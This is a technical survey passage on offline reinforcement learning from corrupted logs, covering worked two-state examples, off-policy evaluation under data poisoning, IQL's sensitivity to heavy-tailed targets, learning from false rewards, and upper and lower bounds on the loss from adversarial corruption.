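The recorded mean reward is $0.765/0.78\approx0.98$ for left and $0.135/0.22\approx0.61$ for right. The estimate for left, the usual action, is almost correct, but right, the rare action, appears to earn 0.61 when it earns nothing. The fault mislabels both actions at the same rate, but the agent went left nine times as often, so more left records are mislabelled as right than the reverse. If the agent had gone right only 1% of the time, about 95% of the records labelled right would really be left, and the recorded mean for right would be about 0.95.

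The average reward in $s_1$ is still 0.9, because moving labels around within a state doesn't change the total. Checking the average reward per state would therefore not reveal the fault. For the same reason, the errors in the policy and the action values cancel when a learner evaluates the behaviour policy entirely from the corrupted log: $0.78\times0.98+0.22\times0.61\approx0.9$. A learner that combines the clean policy with the corrupted values gets $0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.61\approx0.94$, which is too high.

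Swapped state labels do even more damage here. Suppose the rewards in $s_2$ are reversed, with 1 for right and 0 for left, so that the agent usually chooses well in both states. If a fault then swaps 30% of the state labels, most records labelled as going right in $s_1$ actually come from $s_2$, where going right earns a reward of 1.

| Corruption in 30% of records | Mean reward for left in $s_1$ | Mean reward for right in $s_1$ | Gap |
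|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Signs of rewards flipped | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Action labels random | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| State labels swapped | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

### Evaluating a policy from corrupted records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from a log that another policy produced. A hospital might use it to decide whether to adopt a new treatment rule. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual correction, importance sampling, in its 2024 overview of the field. Each logged return gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If nobody knows the behaviour policy, an estimate from the same log takes its place. For a single decision,

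$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i|s_i)}\,r_i.$$

The policy "always right" in $s_1$ has a true value of 0. When it is evaluated on the log with random action labels, only the records labelled right count. Their rewards contribute 0.135 to the average over all records, and the estimate is 0.135 divided by the probability of going right.

Dividing by the corrupted probability, $\pi_B(\text{right}|s_1)=0.22$, gives an estimate of 0.61, while dividing by the true probability, $\pi_b(\text{right}|s_1)=0.10$, gives 1.35. The true behaviour policy therefore produces the worse estimate, which is higher than any reward in the problem.

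The weights should correct for how often each action appears in the log. The label "right" appears in 22% of these records, so a weight based on 10% overcorrects. Neither that weight nor one based on 22% can remove the rewards that the agent earned by going left. Knowing the clean policy doesn't help unless someone also corrects the labels in the records, in which case the same formula gives 0.

Clean data gives a separate reason to prefer an estimated behaviour policy. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that the estimated policy often gives a lower mean squared error than the true one, because it corrects for actions that appear in the log more or less often than expected by chance. Weights for the corrupted log must also match the recorded frequencies, but matching them still leaves an error of 0.61.

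Errors in the weights compound over several decisions because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) gives an example in which the behaviour policy picks one of two actions at random, and the estimates of its action probabilities are too low along the path that matters. If the estimate is 0.45 instead of 0.5, each step inflates the weight by a factor of 1.11. After 50 steps, the weight is nearly 200 times too large.

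*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes small changes to the logged states to push a policy's estimated value as far as possible in a chosen direction. The attacker knows the log, the policy under evaluation and the estimation method, and uses them to compute how sensitive the estimate is to each record. The attacker then shifts the most influential records in the most harmful direction.

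Changing the states affects importance sampling because the evaluator has to fit a model of the behaviour policy to them. Lobo and colleagues' evaluator uses a common safeguard, keeping every fitted probability at or above 0.01, but one step can still multiply a weight by 100. The attack then only has to push the fitted probabilities at many steps towards 0.01.

Five estimators were tested on five simulated medical and control problems. The table shows 95% confidence intervals over ten datasets for the error on three of these problems, as a percentage of the original estimate.

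| Estimator | HIV treatment | Cartpole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q function | 343–441 | 0 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Fitted Q function plus normalised weights | 140–893 | 0 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Per-step weights, not normalised | 1.4–2.4 | 4–41 billion | 98–100 |
| Per-step weights, normalised | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 47–99 |
| Whole-run weights, normalised | 0–0.1 | 0.02–0.05 | 100 |

Estimators that normalise their weights, dividing each by the sum of all the weights, were usually the most robust to corruption. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalising limits the influence of any one record. In the two-state example, it brings the estimate back from 1.35 to 0.61, because the weights based on $\pi_b$ average 2.2 when they should average 1. But the normalised estimators failed on Mountain Car, where the fitted Q function was almost unaffected, so no estimator was safe on every problem.

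The paper is unclear about how much data the attack altered. Its introduction attributes errors of this size to changes in 3–5% of the states, but the results caption gives the altered share as 1.0, which in the paper's notation means every record. In a separate comparison with 5% of the data altered, random changes within the same size limit caused no significant error, so the harm came from choosing where and how to alter the records.

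### Heavy-tailed targets

The biases described so far come from averages that are wrong even with unlimited data. Altered next states can also make some targets so extreme that it is hard to train a network to estimate the average at all.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained IQL for three million steps on logs of simulated robots, then collected 2,048 of its targets $r+\gamma V(s')$ and measured their kurtosis,

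$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^4}{\big(\frac1N\sum_i(X_i-\bar X)^2\big)^2}.$$

Kurtosis is sensitive to rare, extreme values because it uses the fourth power of each deviation from the mean. It is 3 for a normal distribution. Corrupted rewards hardly changed the distribution of the targets, but corrupted next states raised its kurtosis far above the level on clean data. Logs whose targets had higher kurtosis generally gave worse policies.

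If 99% of targets have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% have normal errors with a standard deviation of 10, the kurtosis of the errors is about 77 and the 1% accounts for half of the expected squared error. A few false records then strongly influence a network trained to minimise squared error.

The extreme targets probably come from how IQL learns $V$. IQL trains $V$ only on the first state of each record. The benchmark alters only one of a state's two copies, so $V$ never trains on a noisy next state. Some of these noisy states may be positions that no robot could be in. The network has to extrapolate to them, much as Q-learning does for actions outside the data. IQL avoids such actions, but it has no way to avoid unfamiliar next states.

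A wrong reward changes a target by a limited amount. On a log of a hopping robot recorded during the agent's training, IQL scored 69.7 with random reward corruption but only 1.3 with random next-state corruption. Behaviour cloning, which uses neither rewards nor next states, scored 19.5. On another log of the same robot, half of it from an expert, IQL still scored 69.7 with corrupted next states, so the damage depends heavily on the dataset.

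Kurtosis is only correlated with poor performance, but Yang, Zhong and colleagues also found that IQL did much better when they replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which gives outliers less influence, and this supports their explanation.

### Why the smaller of two estimates can collapse

IQL uses the smaller of its two Q networks' estimates. If the networks' errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the smaller estimate is on average $0.56\sigma$ too low. Q-learning overestimates values for the same reason, because it takes a maximum instead of a minimum.

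Slightly pessimistic value estimates can help when the log is corrupted. The two Q networks' estimates tend to differ more on corrupted records, so taking the minimum lowers the estimated values of those records and reduces their weight in the policy loss. When Yang, Zhong and colleagues removed the second network, IQL did worse under most kinds of corruption. It did better with corrupted next states, where the version with two networks had become unstable and its average Q value on the hopping robot had fallen to extreme negative numbers.

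A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. It leaves out the expectile, which biases the estimate upward, and first assumes that $\sigma$ stays constant. Every step then adds $0.56\sigma$ to the underestimate, so the total approaches a limit of $0.56\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, which is large ($56\sigma$ at $\gamma=0.99$).

The limit disappears if the disagreement grows with the values. Suppose the estimates are negative and $\sigma$ is a fixed fraction $k$ of their size. Apart from the reward, each Bellman update then multiplies their size by $\gamma(1+0.56k)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this factor exceeds 1 when $k$ is above about 1.8%. Each update then lowers the estimates more by taking the minimum than it shrinks them by discounting, so they fall without limit.

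When a method uses the lower of two networks' value estimates, heavy-tailed targets make underestimation more likely, because a few extreme values can move the two networks by different amounts. Using a single network still produces errors, but it avoids taking the lower estimate at every step. Later methods keep some of the pessimism by training more networks and using a quantile of their estimates.

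### How the errors combine in the policy

In the policy that IQL imitates, a corrupted log replaces $\pi_b$ with $\pi_B$ and the advantage $A$ with a corrupted advantage $\tilde A$. For two actions, the odds in the corrupted target policy $\tilde\pi_E$ are

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_E(a_1|s)}{\tilde\pi_E(a_2|s)}=\frac{\pi_E(a_1|s)}{\pi_E(a_2|s)}\times\frac{\pi_B(a_1|s)/\pi_B(a_2|s)}{\pi_b(a_1|s)/\pi_b(a_2|s)}\times e^{\beta(\tilde\Delta-\Delta)},$$

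where $\Delta=A(s,a_1)-A(s,a_2)$ and $\tilde\Delta$ is its corrupted version. The error in the policy and the error in the advantage multiply.

In the two-state example, the target policy derived from a clean log goes right 0.6% of the time in $s_1$ when $\beta=3$. The next table shows how each fault changes the odds of going right.

| Corruption in 30% of records | Factor from the policy | Factor from the advantage | Combined | Probability of right |
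|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of rewards flipped | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.2% |
| Action labels random | 2.5 | 6.7 | 17 | 8.6% |
| State labels swapped | 4.6 | 12.4 | 58 | 24% |

The fault mislabels records of a common, successful action as a rare, unsuccessful one. This makes the rare action look both more common and more rewarding than it is, so both factors favour the bad action here.

Raising $\beta$ helps as long as the corrupted advantages still have the right order. With random action labels, the probability of going right drops from 8.6% at $\beta=3$ to 0.7% at $\beta=10$. But when the attacker makes left look worse by flipping two thirds of its rewards, the target policy's probability of going right rises from 23% at $\beta=3$ to 76% at $\beta=10$. A user who has only the corrupted log can't tell which case applies.

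Yang, Zhong and colleagues use the same product in their analysis. They show that corruption can raise the target policy's probability of a recorded action by a factor of at most $\zeta_i'^2\exp(2\beta\zeta_i)$, where $\zeta'_i$ bounds the ratio of the two behaviour policies and $\zeta_i$ bounds the error in the Bellman target. For random action labels, $\zeta'_i$ is 2.2 and $\zeta_i$ is 0.61, so at $\beta=3$ the bound is about 190, while the actual factor for going right is about 16. The bound is loose because it applies the worst-case error both to the numerator and to the sum that normalises the policy.

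### Good policies from wrong rewards

An algorithm can learn a good policy even when its value estimates are badly wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran standard offline algorithms on logs in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. In one log of a hopping robot, the agent that generated the data stayed upright for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. A pessimistic algorithm called ATAC learned to stay upright for 808 steps when trained with the true rewards, and for at least 997 with each of the three false rewards.

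One explanation for why a corrupted reward may do little harm is that pessimism teaches an algorithm to avoid situations that would later take it outside the data. The algorithm in effect maximises the recorded reward while staying within the states and actions in the log. If every policy that stays within them is good, the reward makes little difference.

In the hopping robot's log, a run ends when the robot falls. Long runs are therefore mostly successful, and a policy that always stays within the data has to keep the robot upright. Li and colleagues call this pattern a length bias. Behaviour cloning can't exploit it in the same way because it copies each action without accounting for whether the data will run out later.

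The theorem guarantees that the learned policy is close to optimal on the true reward if three main conditions hold. The log must cover the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The data must also have a "positive bias", which means that any policy that does well on the false reward while staying within the data is close to optimal on the true reward. The argument depends mostly on this positive bias, which is hard to check without the true reward. But it holds in some recognisable cases, such as a log from an optimal policy or one in which longer runs are reliably better.

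The experiments fit this account. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on three groups of tasks, including robot locomotion and object manipulation. False rewards worked well on logs with a strong length bias and on most expert logs. In most cases, the algorithms at best roughly matched the original behaviour on a simulated running robot whose runs all last 1,000 steps. They also did worse with false rewards on logs that mixed many policies, because such logs contain many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor.

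Three details of the experiments limit what they show about corrupted logs:

- **Records of falls.** For the hopping and walking robots, Li and colleagues deleted the final transitions in which the robot falls. Otherwise falling would count as staying within the data. With negated rewards it could even look attractive, since it ends a run in which most steps now carry a penalty. The deletion itself therefore tells the algorithm something about which behaviour to avoid.
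- **Signals of success.** In the manipulation tasks, they added a signal that ends a run when the robot reaches its goal. Without it, every run lasts 500 steps and the data generally have no positive bias.
- **Choice of settings.** They chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each false reward by testing policies in the real environment with the true reward. Someone who has only a corrupted log can't do this.

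The result is also weaker for IQL, which has no explicit penalty for leaving the data. On the hopping robot's mixed log, IQL kept the robot upright for 599 steps with the true rewards and for between 22 and 223 steps with the false ones. IQL managed only 101 steps with the true rewards after the researchers deleted the falls, so the false rewards are not the only cause of the drop. Yang, Zhong and colleagues use this kind of mixed log for their main experiments, so a length bias probably explains little of the robustness they report for IQL.

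Li and colleagues corrupt only the rewards. Constraining the policy to the data helps because the logged states, actions and next states are real. If a fault alters those, false states and actions become part of the data, and pessimism no longer steers the policy away from them.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also reports that many offline algorithms still do well on D4RL when every reward is replaced with zero or the average reward, though not on logs with very varied behaviour. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the three false rewards to choose datasets. If an algorithm scores well with them, the dataset is unsuitable for comparing methods that learn rewards. The same check would be useful before concluding that a method is robust to corrupted rewards.

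False rewards can be deliberate. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added records without rewards to a log and set the missing rewards to zero. This biases the value estimates, but the extra records reduce sampling error and cover more situations, and these benefits often outweighed the bias.

The tendency to stay within the data can also be a disadvantage. Li and colleagues warn that if the logged behaviour conflicts with what the user wants, even correct rewards may not produce the right policy. Relabelling the rewards also can't easily remove a social bias in the logged decisions, because the algorithm still favours the logged behaviour.

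## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

The examples so far show the effects of particular faults, whereas theorems about corrupted logs cover every fault of a given size. An upper bound limits how much a given algorithm can lose, and a lower bound gives a loss that an adversary can force on any algorithm. The upper bound for IQL is far too loose to predict performance at the corruption rates used in experiments. The lower bounds are more informative. They show that an adversary can do great damage wherever the log has few records, and that when the log's coverage is uneven, a learner needs some information about how much of the log is false.

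### A guarantee for IQL

Yang, Zhong and colleagues compare the policy $\pi_{\rm IQL}$, which IQL learns from the clean log, with $\tilde\pi_{\rm IQL}$, which it learns from the corrupted one. Each is an attempt to imitate a target policy, $\pi_E$ for the clean log and $\tilde\pi_E$ for the corrupted log. With $\beta=1$, their Theorem 3 limits the difference in expected return:

$$V^{\pi_{\rm IQL}}-V^{\tilde\pi_{\rm IQL}}\le\frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big[\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2}\big]+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

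The imitation errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the average KL divergences between each target policy and the policy IQL learns. They usually shrink as the log grows, as in any supervised learning. The last term is the effect of corruption, where $\zeta/N$ is the cumulative corruption level per record.

The constant $M$ describes coverage. For every state-action pair, the clean target policy's visit frequency must be at most $M$ times the pair's frequency in the clean log. The same bound must hold for the corrupted target policy and the corrupted log.

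### How the proof works

The proof starts by inserting the two target policies between the two learned ones:

$$V^{\pi_{\rm IQL}}-V^{\tilde\pi_{\rm IQL}}=\big(V^{\pi_{\rm IQL}}-V^{\pi_E}\big)+\big(V^{\pi_E}-V^{\tilde\pi_E}\big)+\big(V^{\tilde\pi_E}-V^{\tilde\pi_{\rm IQL}}\big).$$

The outer brackets are imitation errors. The middle one is the corruption error, which remains even if the network fits its target perfectly.

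The performance difference lemma, a standard result, turns a difference in return into a difference in actions. For the corruption error it gives

$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\tilde\pi_E}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\tilde\pi_E}}\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a|s)-\tilde\pi_E(a|s)\big)\,Q^{\pi_E}(s,a),$$

where $d^{\pi}$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. No action value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the corruption error is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average sum of absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects the number of steps at which the policies can differ, and the other reflects how much each different action can cost.

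Pinsker's inequality then bounds the sum of absolute differences by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This average is over the states that $\tilde\pi_E$ visits, while the corruption level is averaged over the log. Coverage relates the two averages up to a factor of $M$.

The last ingredient is the limit on the ratio of the two target policies, $\zeta_i'^2\exp(2\beta\zeta_i)$. Its logarithm at $\beta=1$ is $2\log\zeta_i'+2\zeta_i$, so

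$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\tilde\pi_E}\le\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2M}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big(2\log\zeta_i'+2\zeta_i\big)}\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

The published proof applies the factor $M$ before it bounds the ratio. That order is not quite valid, because the logarithm of the ratio is negative for some actions, and multiplying a negative number by $M$ makes it smaller. Bounding the ratio first avoids the problem and gives the same theorem.

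The imitation errors go through the same steps, except that their KL divergences stay in the result as $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$.

### A version for value distributions

Yang, Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for TRACER, which learns distributions of returns but extracts its policy in the same way as IQL. They measure the difference between two value distributions with the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, the distance between a certain return of 5 and an even gamble on 0 or 10 is 5. Their Theorem A.4 states that

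$$W_1\big(q^{\tilde\pi},q^{\pi}\big)\le\frac{2M\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{1-e^{-M\zeta/N}}+\sqrt{1-e^{-\epsilon_1}}+\sqrt{1-e^{-\epsilon_2}}\Big),$$

where $q^\pi$ is the value distribution and $r_{\max}$ limits the expected reward. In place of Pinsker's inequality, the proof uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which says that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. Each square root therefore stays below 1 however large $\zeta$ becomes.

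The exponent in the corruption term is too small. The proof derives the same bound on the ratio as before, with logarithm $2\log\zeta_i'+2\zeta_i$, but $\zeta$ includes $\log\zeta_i'$ only once. A safe exponent is $-2M\zeta/N$. If the corruption alters only rewards and next states, then $\log\zeta_i'=0$ and the printed exponent is correct. The theorem for IQL doesn't have this error because its constant is large enough to include the missing factor.

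The correction makes little difference in practice. In the two-state example with random action labels and $M=1$, the square root from the policy ratio alone is 0.74 with the printed exponent and 0.89 with the safe one.

The theorem's proof averages over the states and actions that follow each state, so its value distribution describes how expected values vary from state to state. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the error of mistaking a certain return of 5 for an equal chance of 0 or 10, although capturing that difference was the reason for learning distributions. The theorem also requires a coverage condition under which the clean target policy visits no state more than $M$ times as often as the corrupted policy does. If corruption leads the policy to a different part of the environment, $M$ becomes very large.

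### The bounds in numbers

The corruption term in the theorem for IQL shrinks to zero as the log grows only if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. Yang, Zhong and colleagues call this a mild assumption. The assumption is reasonable if an attacker can alter only a fixed number of records. But if a faulty sensor corrupts 30% of the records however long the log gets, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the term stays the same size. Their main experiments also corrupt a fixed 30%.

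With random action labels, the policy ratio in the two-state example is 2.2 in both states, so it alone gives $\zeta/N=\log2.2\approx0.79$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $M=1$, the smallest possible $M$, the corruption term is about $17{,}800\,R_{\max}$. Every return lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most $200R_{\max}$, and the theorem, though true, gives no information in this case.

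The corruption term falls below $200R_{\max}$ only if $\zeta/N$ is less than $(1-\gamma)^2/M$, which is at most 0.0001. At $R_{\max}=1$, a record with an entirely wrong next state adds 200 to $\zeta$, so one such record in two million is enough to reach the limit.

TRACER's bound has the same weakness. Its corruption term levels off, but only at $20{,}000\,r_{\max}$ for these values of $\gamma$ and $M$.

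The long horizon is only part of the reason. Suppose each run in the two-state example ends after one decision, and the usual action in each state earns 1 while the other earns 0. At $\beta=1$, the clean target policy takes the wrong action 3.9% of the time and the corrupted one 16.3%. The table shows the corruption error at successive steps of the proof.

| Stage of the proof | Limit on the loss |
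|---|---|
| Actual loss | 0.12 |
| After replacing action values with their maximum | 0.25 |
| After Pinsker's inequality | 0.48 |
| After coverage and the ratio limit | 2.9 |

No policy can lose more than 1 in this problem. Most of the slack comes from the ratio limit, which applies the worst possible ratio to every record. The true KL divergence between the two target policies is about 0.12, but the proof allows values up to 2.8.

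### Assumptions that fail or hide the problem

Continuous actions create a more basic difficulty with the policy ratio. In the theorem, $\pi_B$ comes from counting records, so any action not recorded in a state has probability 0 there. The ratio $\pi_b/\pi_B$ is infinite for those actions, and so is $\zeta$, even if nobody has altered the log. Coverage has the same problem, because almost every state that a policy could visit has a count of zero.

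Replacing the counts with smooth densities does not always make the ratio finite. If the clean policy always takes the same action in a state, any noisy version of that action has zero density under $\pi_b$, so the ratio is still infinite. The imitation errors can also be infinite, because the main experiments train deterministic policies and the KL divergence from a spread-out target policy to a deterministic one is infinite.

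The theorem also assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal value function $V^*$ from the corrupted log. Each false record can then distort only the one Bellman target it enters, and the error can't build up from state to state. In the earlier example of false dead ends, the value learned from the log was about 50, but the theorem would assume the true value of 100.

To justify this assumption, Yang, Zhong and colleagues argue that IQL with the Huber loss recovers $V^*$ given unlimited data. Their argument requires the errors in the targets to average to zero, which rules out the biases that swapped labels and flipped rewards cause. It also requires $\tau$ to approach 1, but their experiments use 0.7.

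The form of the bound is still informative. The loss depends on the average corruption per record, so a little noise in every record need not be disastrous. Errors in the Bellman targets enter the bound in proportion to both their size and $\beta$. They drop out at $\beta=0$, which is behaviour cloning and uses no Bellman targets.

An upper bound for one algorithm can't show that it is more robust than another. An experiment by Yang, Zhong and colleagues provides better evidence. They kept IQL's value functions but trained the policy to maximise $Q$ directly, without imitating the logged actions. With 10% of each of the four elements corrupted, the modified version's performance on two simulated robots dropped almost to zero, well below that of behaviour cloning.

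### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

Zhang and colleagues ask what the best possible algorithm could achieve in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. A problem with finitely many states and actions is a special case, with one feature for each state-action pair. Each run lasts $H$ steps, and the expected reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

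An adversary who can replace a share $c$ of the records can force a loss of order $dHc$ on any algorithm. For example, in a problem with $d$ state-action pairs, at least one pair accounts for no more than $1/d$ of the records. If the adversary makes all its replacements in that pair's records, it controls at least a share $dc$ of them, so it can raise the pair's average recorded reward by $dc$.

Suppose the true reward of some other pair is halfway between the rare pair's original average and its raised one. The log then fits two cases: either it is clean and the rare pair is better by $dc/2$, or the adversary has raised the average and the rare pair is worse by $dc/2$. Whichever pair the learner chooses, it loses $dc/2$ per step in one of these cases, or $dHc/2$ over a run.

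With 50 state-action pairs and $c=1\%$, for example, the rarest pair makes up at most 2% of the log. The adversary can therefore corrupt at least half of that pair's records.

The adversary only has to change rewards, and it can plan the attack without seeing the individual records. Collecting more data doesn't help the learner, because the adversary's budget grows with the log. Choosing in advance how often to sample each pair doesn't help either, since some pair must still be the rarest.

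Once $d$ reaches $1/c$, the adversary can control every record of some pair. At the benchmark rate of 30%, four pairs are enough, as in the two-state example. The benchmark attacks, which corrupt randomly chosen records, are much less harmful.

The dependence on $d$ distinguishes this problem from related ones in statistics. Zhang and colleagues note that robust methods can estimate the mean of a high-dimensional distribution with an error that doesn't grow with the dimension. In reinforcement learning, each state-action pair in the log poses a separate estimation problem, and the adversary can concentrate on one of them.

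### Algorithms that come close to the limit

Zhang and colleagues obtain an upper bound by modifying least-squares value iteration, which starts at the last step of a run and works backwards, fitting a linear regression to the Bellman targets at each step. They replace ordinary least squares with a robust regression method, of the kind statisticians have developed, that tolerates a share of false records.

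Their first result requires full coverage. Let $\xi$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average matrix $\phi\phi^\top$ over the clean log, where $\phi$ is the vector of features. In a problem with finitely many pairs, $\xi$ is the rarest pair's share of the log. With unlimited data, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{(\sigma+H)H^2c}{\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The best possible $\xi$ is $1/d$, so for a very even log this is about $dH^3c$ when the noise is small. That matches the lower bound except for a factor of $H^2$. The algorithm doesn't need to know $c$, but the bound is informative only if $c$ is smaller than $\xi$. In the two-state example, $\xi$ is 5%.

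Most logs don't cover every action well, so the second result compares the learned policy with any policy that the log covers. Its coverage constant $\kappa$ plays a similar role to $M$. In a finite problem, $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a state-action pair and how often the clean log contains that pair.

The algorithm must now be pessimistic, so it subtracts a penalty from each value. In a finite problem, the part of the penalty due to corruption is about $H\sqrt{c/\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the state-action pair's share of the log. At $c=1\%$, this is $0.14H$ for a pair that makes up half the log and $0.45H$ for one that makes up 5%. With unlimited data and moderate reward noise, the loss is at most of order $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa c}$.

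With weaker coverage, the upper bound depends on $\sqrt c$ instead of $c$. If 1% of the log is false, $\sqrt c$ is 10%. The lower bound is still proportional to $c$, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better penalty could close the gap between the two bounds.

### Why the amount of corruption has to be known

The penalty depends on $c$, so the user has to supply $c$ or a close upper bound. Zhang and colleagues show that this requirement is unavoidable when coverage is partial, at least for algorithms that find the best policy from clean data.

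The proof uses a choice between two actions. Suppose that $a_1$ makes up 5% of a log and every record of it has a reward of 1. The other 95% of records are of $a_2$, which earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the log is clean, $a_1$ always earns 1. But the log would be identical if $a_1$ never earned anything and an adversary with a budget of 5% had changed all its rewards from 0 to 1.

An algorithm that finds the best action from any clean log, given enough data, has to choose $a_1$. If the log is corrupt, $a_2$ is the better action, and the algorithm loses 0.5 in reward per decision even though 95% of the records are of $a_2$. A cautious learner that knew 5% of the log might be false would choose $a_2$. The same construction works for any $c$ up to one half.

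This is consistent with the guarantee for full coverage, which does not require knowing $c$. That guarantee gives no information here because the rarer action's share is only 5%, which is no larger than $c$. An online learner could resolve the uncertainty by trying $a_1$ a few times.

IQL doesn't take $c$ as an input either. The impossibility result doesn't apply to it, because with a fixed $\beta$ it generally fails to find the best policy even from clean data. A learner that chooses $a_1$ with probability $q$ loses $0.5(1-q)$ if the log is clean and $0.5q$ if it is corrupt. The two losses always add up to 0.5, and $\beta$ determines how IQL divides them:

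| | Probability of $a_1$ | Loss if the log is clean | Loss if it is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL's target policy, $\beta=3$ | 19% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| IQL's target policy, $\beta=10$ | 89% | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Always the action with the higher recorded mean | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

Choosing $\beta$ is therefore partly a guess about how far to trust rare records with unusually good results. Weighted imitation is robust partly because it stays close to what appears most often in the log, but this makes it perform worse when the rare records are accurate.

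### Neural networks and other function classes

Linear features are a strong restriction. Ye and colleagues prove a bound for general function classes, which can include neural networks. The class must contain the optimal action-value function and the Bellman target of every candidate value function. Their algorithm gives less weight to records about which the data provide little other information. For $n$ runs of $H$ steps, its loss is at most of order

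$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N}{n\,C_{\mathcal F}}}+\frac{\zeta}{n\,C_{\mathcal F}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal N$ is the covering number, roughly the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to a given precision. The constant $C_{\mathcal F}$ measures coverage. For any two functions in the class, their average squared difference over the log must be at least $C_{\mathcal F}$ times their largest squared difference anywhere. As before, $\zeta$ in this paper is the total gap in the Bellman targets and has no term for actions.

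The first part of the bound is the sampling error for clean data, and corruption adds the second part. With 10,000 runs and $\zeta=100$, the addition is $0.01/C_{\mathcal F}$. Corruption doesn't change the order of the error as long as $\zeta$ grows no faster than $\sqrt n$. If a fixed share of the log is false, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $n$, and this bound doesn't shrink to zero either.

In a linear problem with good coverage, $C_{\mathcal F}$ is about $1/d$, so corruption adds about $d\zeta/n$ to the suboptimality bound. Ye and colleagues adapt the rare-pair argument to prove a lower bound of the same order, which holds even for algorithms that know $\zeta$.

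Ye and colleagues present the result as an improvement on the $\sqrt c$ bound of Zhang and colleagues, but the two bounds assume different kinds of coverage. One version of Ye and colleagues' theorem requires coverage of only the optimal policy, but its coverage coefficient includes the record weights, which depend on $\zeta$. The simpler version above removes the weights by requiring $C_{\mathcal F}>0$, which for linear problems is essentially full coverage. Under full coverage, Zhang and colleagues' bound was already proportional to $c$.

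The algorithm also needs $\zeta$ to set its weights and penalties. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues tune the corresponding setting instead. They suggest a default proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, based on results for online learning, where this choice tolerates corruption up to about $\sqrt n$. They describe learning with an unknown corruption level as an open problem.

All these bounds get worse as the number of features grows. Tran and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 AISTATS conference, study sparse problems, in which there may be more features than records but only a few features matter. They obtain useful guarantees even when the log covers just one good policy. Their actor-critic algorithm avoids a separate penalty for each state and action because such penalties can become too large in sparse problems. Sparsity helps when each record carries information about many features, but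 it doesn't remove the lower bound by itself. If each state-action pair has its own feature, an adversary can still concentrate the corruption on the rarest pair.

### What the guarantees require

The table compares the corruption terms and their conditions but omits sampling and imitation errors. It uses the safe exponent for TRACER and assumes moderate reward noise in the two bounds for linear problems.

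| Result | Corruption term | Coverage | Corruption level known? | Loss compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhong and colleagues | $\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{M\zeta/N}$ | Each log covers its own target policy | No | IQL on clean data |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | $\frac{2Mr_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{1-e^{-2M\zeta/N}}$ | As above, and the policies visit similar states | No | The same method on clean data |
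| Zhang and colleagues, full coverage | $H^3c/\xi$ | All features | No | The optimal policy |
| Zhang and colleagues, partial coverage | $H^2d\sqrt{\kappa c}$ | The comparison policy | Yes | Any covered policy |
| Ye and colleagues | $\zeta/(nC_{\mathcal F})$ | Enough to distinguish all functions in the class | Yes | The optimal policy |

The two results for weighted imitation need no corruption level, partly because they guarantee less. They compare the learned policy with the one the same method would have learned from clean data, and that policy may itself be poor. Yang, Zhong and colleagues say that their bound matches the $\sqrt c$ of Zhang and colleagues, but they rely on the inequality $\zeta\le cN$, which fails in the two-state example.

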